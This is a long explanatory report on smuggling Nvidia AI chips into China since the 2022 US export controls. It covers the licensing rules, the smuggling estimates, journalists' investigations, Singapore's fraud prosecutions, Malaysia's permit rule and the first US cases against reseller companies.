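# The scale of AI chip smuggling into China and the prosecution of diversion networks

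## October 2022 to 2024: the chip controls and the first smuggling networks

AI chip smuggling is the physical movement of advanced processors, most of them Nvidia's, into China without the export licence that US law requires. The trade dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to China without a licence. For about a year the traffic looked small. By mid-2024 reporters were meeting brokers who described deals worth more than $100 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives a median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought in computing capacity equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025.

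The ban has changed several times. In January 2026 BIS began to judge applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and in March Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had recently approved the sale of some AI chips there. The administration's declared policy is still to keep the most advanced chips out of China, which David Feith described as its "topline" position in testimony in June 2026.

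An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in running a neural network. These chips are commonly called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they developed from video hardware. The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip when BIS wrote the first rule. The H100 and H200 belong to the generation called Hopper, and the B200 and B300 belong to its successor, Blackwell. Large models run on servers, which companies such as Supermicro and Dell build by mounting chips, usually eight at a time, in a machine with its own memory, power supply, cooling and fast internal links. A large data centre holds thousands of these servers. The difference between chips and servers matters for smuggling because one traveller can carry a few chips through an airport, while a server travels as freight and leaves shipping papers.

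### What the rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced chips, and computers that contain them, on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. The bureau cited China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and the use of AI for surveillance. It released the rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip provisions took effect two weeks later.

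The 2022 rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and whose speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Multiplying by it puts chips that work with shorter and longer numbers on the same scale. For example, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TOPS at 16 bits both give 4,800. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, which gives 4,992, slightly above the threshold.

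To get a licence, which is the government's permission for a transaction, an exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. Officials then judge the application under a published policy. For these chips BIS set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse the application unless the exporter gives them a reason to approve it. A licence is also required to re-export the chips from a third country to China or to transfer them from one holder to another inside China. A companion provision extends the requirement to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without it the rule would have had a large gap, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

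The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a chip that failed either one was legal to sell. According to *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen's 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee, Nvidia took finished A100s and blew fuses on them to cut the link speed, leaving the processing power unchanged. It sold these as the A800, and a matching H800 followed for the H100. Officials had assumed that a special model for China would take years to develop. Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, heard from former officials that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. Nobody has published exact sales figures for the two chips, but Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over those twelve months, for all products, exceeded $9 billion. The legal sales are probably a large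 part of why so little smuggling surfaced in the first year, because a company that could order H800s legally had little reason to pay a smuggler's margin for H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, made it illegal to ship the A800 and H800 to China. The bureau replaced its old measure with one it calls total processing performance, so a slower link no longer exempted a powerful chip from the controls. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes also blocked a second workaround, in which a buyer combined many smaller chips to match one restricted chip.

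At the same time, BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, citing the risk of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one. Exporters now needed a licence for every country, apart from certain partners, on three US lists covering national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes. Under the 2023 rule, applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval. Applications had a presumption of denial if they were for embargoed countries, including China, or on behalf of a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one. Even for a destination on none of the lists, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from training models in data centres they set up abroad.

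The controls depended heavily on what a seller "knows". The 2023 rule did not require a licence for Singapore or Malaysia as destinations, and both appear repeatedly in later cases. A local company with no visible Chinese parent could buy H100s there without US government review. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot escape the rule by ignoring suspicious signs, and BIS publishes "red flags" that call for further questions. But the five it added in 2023 deal largely with chip production and supercomputers, and would not obviously cover a newly founded Singapore company with a large budget.

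Estimates of smuggling exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres and use over the internet. Such use generally breaks no US rule, as Epoch AI notes, though there are limits on who the customer can be and what they can do.

### What a prosecutor must prove

*Penalties*, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 in the U.S. Code, sets out the criminal offence. The unlawful acts include exporting without a required licence, helping or causing someone else to do so, and making false statements to the Commerce Department in connection with an export. They also include buying, selling, storing, transporting or financing goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A broker or freight agent can therefore commit the offence without being the exporter.

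An export control violation is a crime only if it is committed willfully. In a typical chip case, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the goods needed a licence for that destination or buyer, that nobody had obtained one, and that the defendant took part and did so willfully. American courts generally read "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Shipping records and serial numbers can provide much of the proof for the other elements. Proving willfulness usually takes additional evidence, such as messages between the parties, forged paperwork or a cooperating insider.

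Each violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a convicted defendant also forfeits the goods and the gross proceeds. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum as a completed export. A conviction therefore doesn't require proof that any chips reached China, which matters when estimating the size of the trade from court cases.

BIS can also impose civil penalties, which do not require the violation to be wilful. The maximum is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlawful sale worth $100 million could bring a fine of up to $200 million. BIS can also revoke the violator's licences and bar it from exporting controlled goods. Such a ban might well hurt a large server maker more than the fine.

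### From Nvidia to the data centre, and out of the chain

In a lawful sale, Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC makes it, and a server maker buys it and builds it into a complete machine. The server maker sells the machine to the company that will run it, either directly or through a distributor. A freight firm ships the machines, somebody declares them to customs, and technicians install them in a data centre, where the owner may use them or rent them out.

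Hardware can leave this chain at several points. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study by Barath Harithas, divides the route into procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port, and transshipment through a third country. At procurement, the weak point is the buyer's identity, because a pass-through company can order in its own name for a concealed customer. Every later document can then be accurate except about who the goods are for. At customs, the weak point is the description of the goods on the papers, and at the port and in the third country it is the carrier and the consignee. Harithas counts 11 tactics across the four stages and argues that they compound, so that assessing each one alone understates the risk. Servers can also leave the chain later, after a real data centre has installed them and an inspector has seen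 them.

Each handover makes it harder for the original seller to know where its product went. In an August 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by Business Standard (2024), Nvidia and other American companies said that they followed the rules and could not control the whole distribution chain. The Times found no evidence that the banned chips on sale in China had come directly from Nvidia. Even if both points are true, it remains unclear how carefully companies earlier in the chain checked where the chips were going.

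The government was not looking very hard either, mostly because it lacked staff. Its main tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS carried out about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. That figure covers every kind of controlled product, and about nine-tenths of the checks took place after shipment. A more basic problem, according to CNAS, was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where a given chip was supposed to be, so an inspector could not easily notice that it was missing.

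Once the chips are in China, the seller's legal risk mostly disappears. The US claims jurisdiction over transfers between parties inside China, but Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal there, and no Chinese court enforces the US rules. A Shenzhen shop owner who breaks those rules by selling H100s can still advertise, quote prices and talk to foreign reporters. This open resale trade, known as the grey market, is why so much of the early evidence comes from the Chinese end of the supply chain.

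### Counting capacity, and what the capacity is for

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI defines by dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication, including those by zero. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion of these operations per second (TOPS) and the A100 at 624, so one A100 counts as 0.315 H100e. Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions therefore lists a case of 400 A100s as 126 H100e. A Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100e. The unit leaves out memory and link speed, so two stocks with the same H100e total can differ a lot in what they are good for.

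How useful the chips are depends on whether they are used for training or serving. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through many chips at once for weeks or months, adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers along the way. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model to answer requests or drive agents, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Allen cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s for the final training run of its V3 model. A thousand chips running around the clock would take about 116 days to do that. The figure excludes the hundreds of experiments beforehand, the fine-tuning afterwards, and all of the serving.

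Training and serving a model also strain the hardware differently. Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, so it made sense for BIS to restrict link speed in 2022 if training was the worry. Serving depends more on how fast each chip can read its own memory, and one server, or a handful, can often hold a working copy of the model. Feith points out that the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia developed for China to comply with the rules, has enhanced memory bandwidth that makes it useful for large-scale AI deployment. A state that had stolen a finished model would only need to serve it, so too few smuggled chips to train a frontier model might still be enough to run one.

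### The forecast of October 2023

In the month BIS tightened the rules, CNAS published a best guess that the number of controlled chips smuggled into China in 2023 would be in the hundreds, "but plausibly in the low thousands". CNAS acknowledged that its evidence was thin, consisting of accounts from the Shenzhen markets and a video on Chinese social media of a person who seemed to have obtained four H100s. In a longer report, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) likewise judged that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent".

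CNAS thought that independent entrepreneurs were doing most of the smuggling, without much help from the state, but it expected this to change for three reasons. Powerful models would become a higher priority for the Chinese state, industry and military. The gap between the chips sold legally in China and those sold elsewhere would grow, because the export threshold stayed fixed while the best chips kept improving, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every two years. And the world's stock of controlled chips, which CNAS estimated at about one million at the time, would grow quickly, so there would be more to divert.

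CNAS estimated that Chinese actors could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they set out to smuggle at scale. Its simulations of the most likely routes gave results from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, the top of that range being about 4 percent of world production in 2025. CNAS presented these numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible, and a range that spans three orders of magnitude is too wide to support much more than that.

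CNAS also proposed a limit on how much smuggling to tolerate. A frontier laboratory in 2023 needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to develop a general-purpose model, so enforcement should ideally keep smuggling well below that, at tens or hundreds of chips a year. Smuggling was already at or above that limit in the year when CNAS judged it small. The limit is based on the number of chips needed for training, and a buyer who only wants to run a model could make use of fewer.

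The guess for 2023 may well have been right. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. His industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024, within a few months of the A800 and H800 becoming illegal to ship.

### What the investigations of 2024 found

The Wall Street Journal reported first, in July 2024. It found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and was in direct contact with 25 of them. Many said they received dozens of chips a month. Buyers could usually expect delivery within weeks, and some sellers offered whole eight-chip servers for about $300,000, according to Semafor's summary of the findings, *China’s underground AI chip market* (2024). One supplier's courier, a 26-year-old Chinese student, packed six Nvidia cards with personal luggage in Singapore in autumn 2023 and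 was paid $600, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. Semafor's summary describes the quantities as too small for a technology giant but sufficient for a start-up or a small research institute.

A count of sellers is good evidence that a market exists and that buyers can find it, but weak evidence of how many chips are sold. If each of 70 distributors sold two dozen chips a month, the total would be about 20,000 a year. If only one in five had its own stock, and the rest were swindlers or middlemen quoting the same wholesaler's goods, the total would be about 4,000. The Journal's contact with 25 sellers reduces this uncertainty a little, but a conversation with a dealer doesn't confirm a delivery. It is just as possible that the estimate is too low, because a distributor that sells many chips has regular customers and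 little need to advertise.

In August 2024, The New York Times reported that it had found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Its reporter spoke to 11 vendors, several of whom said that companies often ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One trader showed evidence that more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips had been shipped from Hong Kong to the mainland in April for $103 million, or about $50,000 a chip. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* notes that these sales were much larger than any previously known and that the exact quantities remained unclear. Epoch AI values what appears to be the same consignment at roughly $50 million at the server maker's price, which would mean the buyer paid about double to get the chips without a licence.

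The largest claims came from The Information, a technology news outlet. According to Allen's summary, its journalists interviewed participants in eight distinct H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024, and each network provided evidence of completed transactions worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, $100 million buys 2,000 chips, so eight networks would account for 16,000. This estimate assumes that the brokers told the truth and that no two networks described the same goods. Both assumptions are doubtful, because brokers can attract customers by exaggerating their size, and a chip that passes through two brokers leaves an invoice with each. The estimate could also be too low, because $100 million was a minimum and the reporters probably did not reach every network in the country. Two broker deals in Epoch AI's table of reported cases, for 2,400 and 4,800 chips, also exceed the 2,000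 chips that this minimum would buy. A broker's invoices and photographs can therefore give some support to a claim about one deal, but they cannot show what share of the trade it represented.

The non-profit research group C4ADS, which traces illicit trade through public records, supported the Times investigation by examining procurement notices from Chinese universities and state institutes. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 of these documents and identified 12 state-affiliated entities that were buying restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls. Some of the buyers in the documents had been placed, for supporting China's military modernisation, on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. Others were large state-affiliated universities and laboratories.

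This is the firmest evidence of the four on who wanted the chips, because the buyers recorded it themselves for domestic reasons. It is also the least informative on the number of chips. Private companies, which presumably buy most of the AI hardware in China, publish no tenders. A contract notice records an order and does not prove delivery, and some of the chips could have entered China lawfully before the ban and been resold afterwards. C4ADS also used trade records to follow a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips, and that had sent similar hardware to a consignee in Beijing. The records give investigators a strong lead, but they do not show that the servers from Taiwan were the ones sent to Beijing.

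A later project by the same group suggests how little such records catch. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than the price of one eight-chip server in the Journal's report, and all 50 together were worth about an eighth of the single consignment that the trader showed to the Times. Either the brokers exaggerated wildly or most of the trade moved under descriptions that a search of public records does not find. The second seems much more likely because prosecutors later alleged diversions far larger than anything a broker had claimed in 2024, though those allegations are still largely unproven.

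Allen relays an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. The estimate relied on anonymous sources. DeepSeek said that it had trained V3 on H800s, and Allen finds this plausible because many of its engineering choices make most sense for chips with slow links. He adds that a company with illegal H100s would have good reason not to disclose them, and that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s while keeping H100s elsewhere in its data centres.

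By the end of 2024, there was reason to distrust official inspections as well. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory site visit by Nvidia, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. But The Information reported in December 2024, as Allen told the subcommittee, that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers already in China and attached them to other machines for the inspectors to find. An inspector who only checked labels against a list would pass that site, so a clean inspection record from those years is poor evidence that the servers had stayed where the buyer said they were.

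## 2025: Singapore's fraud case, Malaysia's permit rule and the black market during the H20 ban

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and the next day prosecutors charged three of them with fraud: Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national. According to charge sheets quoted in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, prosecutors accuse Woon and Wei of telling a server supplier in 2024 that the goods would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". They accuse Li of claiming in 2023 that the end user would be Luxuriate Your Life, a company that police say he controlled.

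According to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*, prosecutors told the court that the case against Woon and Wei involved about US$250 million and the case against Li US$140 million. They also believed that Wei had received an eight-figure dividend, and Woon a seven-figure bonus, from a company in the case. The totals in both cases exceed the $103 million consignment that a trader had described to The New York Times the year before. But they are allegations about purchases, and a purchase in the name of a false end user doesn't show that anything reached China.

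Singapore's government said it did not know where the servers had ended up. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) states that Dell and Supermicro supplied the machines to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, could not say whether Malaysia was the final destination, and he had no count of the servers. He said only that officials "assessed" that they might include Nvidia chips. He had asked Malaysia and the United States for information because "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

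### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore enforces only its own laws, not American export controls. Shanmugam restated this to Parliament in a reply that his ministry published as *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). The government "expects" companies to take foreign controls into account, but its prosecutors cannot charge anyone with lacking an American licence.

Singapore can prosecute lies told there as fraud, which Shanmugam described as making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have. For these charges, prosecutors have to show that the buyers dishonestly told the suppliers something untrue about the end user. They don't have to establish which chips the equipment contained, whether those chips needed a licence, or whether they crossed into China. An American export case depends on whether a licence was required, and prosecutors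 must also prove willfulness. The maximum sentence for each charge is 20 years in both countries.

The drawback of a fraud charge is that it treats the suppliers as the deceived party, so much of the evidence is in their order forms and emails. The defence could also argue that a supplier was not deceived if its own staff knew where the machines were going. This question arises for Supermicro because in March 2026 American prosecutors charged its co-founder and two other men in a separate smuggling case.

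### From three defendants to five

Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and widened the case in July. They allege that Wei, Lim and Woon, senior officers of the Aperia group of companies, ran a conspiracy from November 2023 to February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The three allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li's two fraud charges concern statements to Supermicro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them out, and that he was its employee. Prosecutors also charged the three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, the first companies to be prosecuted in the investigation.

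Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, alleging that Wei put some S$38 million of criminal proceeds into it. Wei faces 11 charges. He and the Aperia companies are contesting all of them, and their lawyers have asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

On 12 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of acquiring the benefits of crime, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Shi was NJ Global Financial's chief operating officer and also sat on the board of Superphi. Between May 2024 and February 2025 these firms made 41 purchases from Aperia International, for a total of 917 servers, according to charge sheets summarised in Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which draws on Channel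 NewsAsia. Police treat the servers themselves as proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. On that theory, a later buyer commits an offence if it takes the servers with reasonable grounds to believe they are criminal proceeds, even if it never spoke to Dell. Both companies also face charges, and they and Shi are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Nobody in the case had gone to trial by late November 2026.

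Many of the 917 servers probably held fewer than eight chips or chips weaker than the H100, so multiplying 917 by eight would not give a reliable chip count. Fakti puts the servers' total value at more than US$100 million, which is about $110,000 each unless the true figure is far higher. Eight-chip servers sold in China for about $300,000 in 2024. Even if half of that price was a smuggler's markup, a full H100 server should have cost well over $110,000. The authorities don't claim that every server contained Nvidia processors.

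The evidence from China came from journalists. Bloomberg found that 22 Dell servers bought by Aperia Cloud Services ended up with a company in Shanghai, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Bloomberg's reporters used documents submitted to Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale. Dell confirmed that it stopped all sales to Aperia International in February 2025 over diversion concerns. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and how the servers got to Shanghai remains unclear.

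The 22 servers contained H800s, the chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. A Singapore company could order the faster H100 without a licence, so it had little obvious reason to want H800s unless somebody was selling off leftover stock. But shipping H800s to China was legal until November 2023, so whether this transfer broke American rules depends on when it happened.

### What Nvidia's Singapore revenue measures

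Much of the early suspicion of Singapore came from its share of Nvidia's revenue, which represented far more computing hardware than a city-state could plausibly install. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, second only to the United States, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. In one quarter the share reached 22 percent.

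The figure is based on where Nvidia sent its invoices. A multinational can have its Singapore office pay for chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in another country, and Nvidia's accounts for that year would list the sale under Singapore. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Business Times. In its 2026 financial year, Nvidia began listing revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. The United States, Taiwan and China then accounted for 98 percent, leaving at most 2 percent for Singapore and all other countries combined. Because the accounting method had changed, the drop can't be used to measure changes in smuggling.

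Tan's figure doesn't rule out diversion through Singapore either. One percent of Nvidia's revenue that year was about $1.3 billion, more than three times the sums in the first fraud charges. The billing figure also would not have included the sales that prosecutors now allege. When Nvidia sells chips to Dell, Nvidia's books list Dell as the buyer, and a later sale of finished servers to a company in Singapore appears only in Dell's books. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about diversion through server makers.

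### The H20 ban and the trade in Blackwell servers

While Singapore's police were examining the seized records, the US government closed the largest legal route for Nvidia chips into China, sales of the weaker H20. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence, and a few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors in May that this would reduce its sales by about $8 billion in the quarter ending in late July.

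The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal for the company to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

By then Beijing itself had started to discourage the purchases. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden means of tracking a chip or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In August Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Even with American permission, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

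In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese suppliers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban. It relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. This is better evidence than the advertisements and vendor conversations from 2024, because contracts record agreed quantities and prices. But like the brokers' invoices from 2024, the contracts do not prove delivery and may count some servers twice.

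The B200, a Blackwell chip that had never been legal to ship to China without a licence, was in greatest demand. Suppliers mostly sold it in ready-built servers of eight chips for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000), and the newspaper put the premium over the American price at roughly 50%. If every sale had been a B200 server at $450,000, $1 billion would have bought around 2,200 servers, or nearly 18,000 chips, but the actual sales also included H100s and H200s.

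The largest seller the Financial Times identified was a company in Anhui province whose name translates as "Gate of the Era". It was founded in February 2025, and the newspaper estimated its sales at close to $400 million. If that is right, this one firm handled about two-fifths of the reported trade, and its sales were somewhat more than the combined value of Singapore's first charges. The trade therefore looks more concentrated than in 2023 and 2024, when it relied on scattered couriers and shop counters. That would make it easier to disrupt if the seller were not in Anhui, beyond the reach of US law.

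Nvidia replied that building data centres out of smuggled products was a losing proposition, technically and economically, because it gives service and support only to authorised products. The argument has some merit, since a buyer without a warranty has to find spare parts and engineers elsewhere, and in a large training cluster even a few failed machines can hold up the rest. But buyers who pay a premium of about 50 percent have presumably accounted for the missing support. In its reply, Nvidia questioned whether the purchases were wise but didn't dispute that the sales took place.

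The H20 ban was probably only part of the cause of the surge. Gate of the Era was in business before the ban, and B200 servers were reaching customers outside China in volume for the first time that spring, so smugglers would have had a new product to offer anyway. But distributors told the newspaper that sales of restricted chips fell once the H20 was due to return, which suggests that some buyers treated the two as substitutes. Smuggling replaced only a small part of the lost H20 sales. The reported $1 billion, at inflated prices, was about an eighth of the H20 revenue that Nvidia expected to lose over roughly the same period.

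### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia was the last confirmed stop for the servers in the Singapore case. On 14 July 2025, the day Nvidia announced the H20's return, Malaysia introduced a rule requiring a Strategic Trade Permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists the rule as Directive No. 1/2025 of the Strategic Trade Controller, the official who administers the system.

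The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Any person or company that knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that unlisted goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting them or shipping them through Malaysia. Breaches of the Act can bring fines and prison. The ministry called the rule a way to close regulatory gaps while it considered adding AI chips to the list, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025).

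Smugglers are unlikely to give the required 30 days' notice, but the rule makes it an offence under Malaysian law to send the chips out without a permit. Malaysian customs and police therefore have an offence to charge without having to enforce an American rule. Singapore similarly relied on its own law by bringing fraud charges.

The rule applies only when chips leave the country. Importing them requires no permit or licence, the ministry confirmed in a November 2026 statement reported in CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Customs therefore has no record of arrivals to check for missing servers. On 1 December, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to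 enforce curbs*.

The rule's legal force is also in some doubt. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, which is hard to reconcile with a permit rule in force since July 2025. Johari has said that the Digital Ministry is reviewing whether existing laws cover the re-export of restricted GPUs. One possible explanation is that section 12 depends on what the exporter knew or suspected about misuse, so a permit requirement based on it may be open to challenge until the chips are on the list. No court seems to have tested this.

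Malaysian police opened an investigation under the Act in April 2025, after American allegations about proxy companies and diversion through Malaysia. Nineteen months later the home minister would not say whether it had found evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Customs is separately checking whether a local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation, re-exported any of its chips. No Malaysian prosecution over AI chips had come to light by the end of November 2026. Yet Johari said that month that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the national news agency. It is not obvious why nobody has been charged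 if officials know of such parties.

He responded on 12 November 2026 by announcing a disclosure law. It would require data centres to report who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. He later narrowed the last item to GPUs under US export controls, and the government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Until then, operators need not reveal their customers. A colocation company, which rents out floor space, power and cooling, may know little about who uses the machines inside.

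Counting imports would fill the gap at the border, but a count alone is easy to satisfy. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's objection that power consumption cannot show how many accelerators a site holds, and that Johari did not say whether operators must report models and serial numbers or whether anyone will inspect. Smugglers had already copied serial numbers to fool inspectors by 2024, so even a list of serial numbers would need physical checks. Having Chinese customers does not make a site suspicious either. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and most of those customers rent computing power without moving any hardware.

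### Evidence in three jurisdictions

Singapore can prove facts about people and money that US authorities would struggle to establish. Its police can raid offices, freeze a house, read local bank records and question the staff who placed the orders. If prosecutors prove the charges, they will have established 41 resales of servers that a buyer had promised to keep.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November 2026 that the supplier, Supermicro, had given "limited cooperation" in the wider investigation. The ministry had also asked the US Department of Justice and the FBI for help several times since September 2025 and had received "limited information or assistance", according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Supermicro disputes that its cooperation was limited and says it has engaged with every request from Singapore,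 according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* The police had already concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence of offences by a former Megaspeed executive over possible false declarations about servers. They could not determine whether the declarations were false without records from other countries.

The US government is in roughly the opposite position. It can compel an American server maker to hand over orders, serial numbers and internal messages, and it can certify that nobody obtained a licence, but it has no power to search an office in Singapore or open a container in a Malaysian port. Neither side seems to share information well with the other. Shanmugam told Parliament in April 2026 that the Americans had not approached Singapore about any local parties to the previous month's Supermicro indictment.

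Malaysia holds its own export records and now has a specific machine to look for in them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg found a rack with 72 Blackwell chips listed as loan collateral in Chinese filings and entered its serial number into a public warranty database. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, then traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte told reporters that it had obtained every export permit it needed and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. The rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, too much to carry out in luggage. Malaysia's permit rule was already in force when the customer took delivery. If the rack left through a Malaysian port, customs can check whether anyone applied for a permit without waiting for evidence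 from Washington or Beijing.

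## August 2025 to October 2026: US cases against shell companies and resellers

American prosecutors can start with the companies that bought the hardware inside the United States. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so a reseller in Texas can order H100s on much the same terms as a Texas data centre. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the Justice Department announced four cases involving small companies of this kind. Only the Houston case has produced guilty pleas, and the allegations against the other defendants are unproven.

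### ALX Solutions, California

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Agents arrested Yang on 2 August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. Prosecutors charged both with violating the Export Control Reform Act, alleging that they sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips and other technology to China between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The chips included Nvidia H100s, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond, and no plea or verdict seems to have been made public since.

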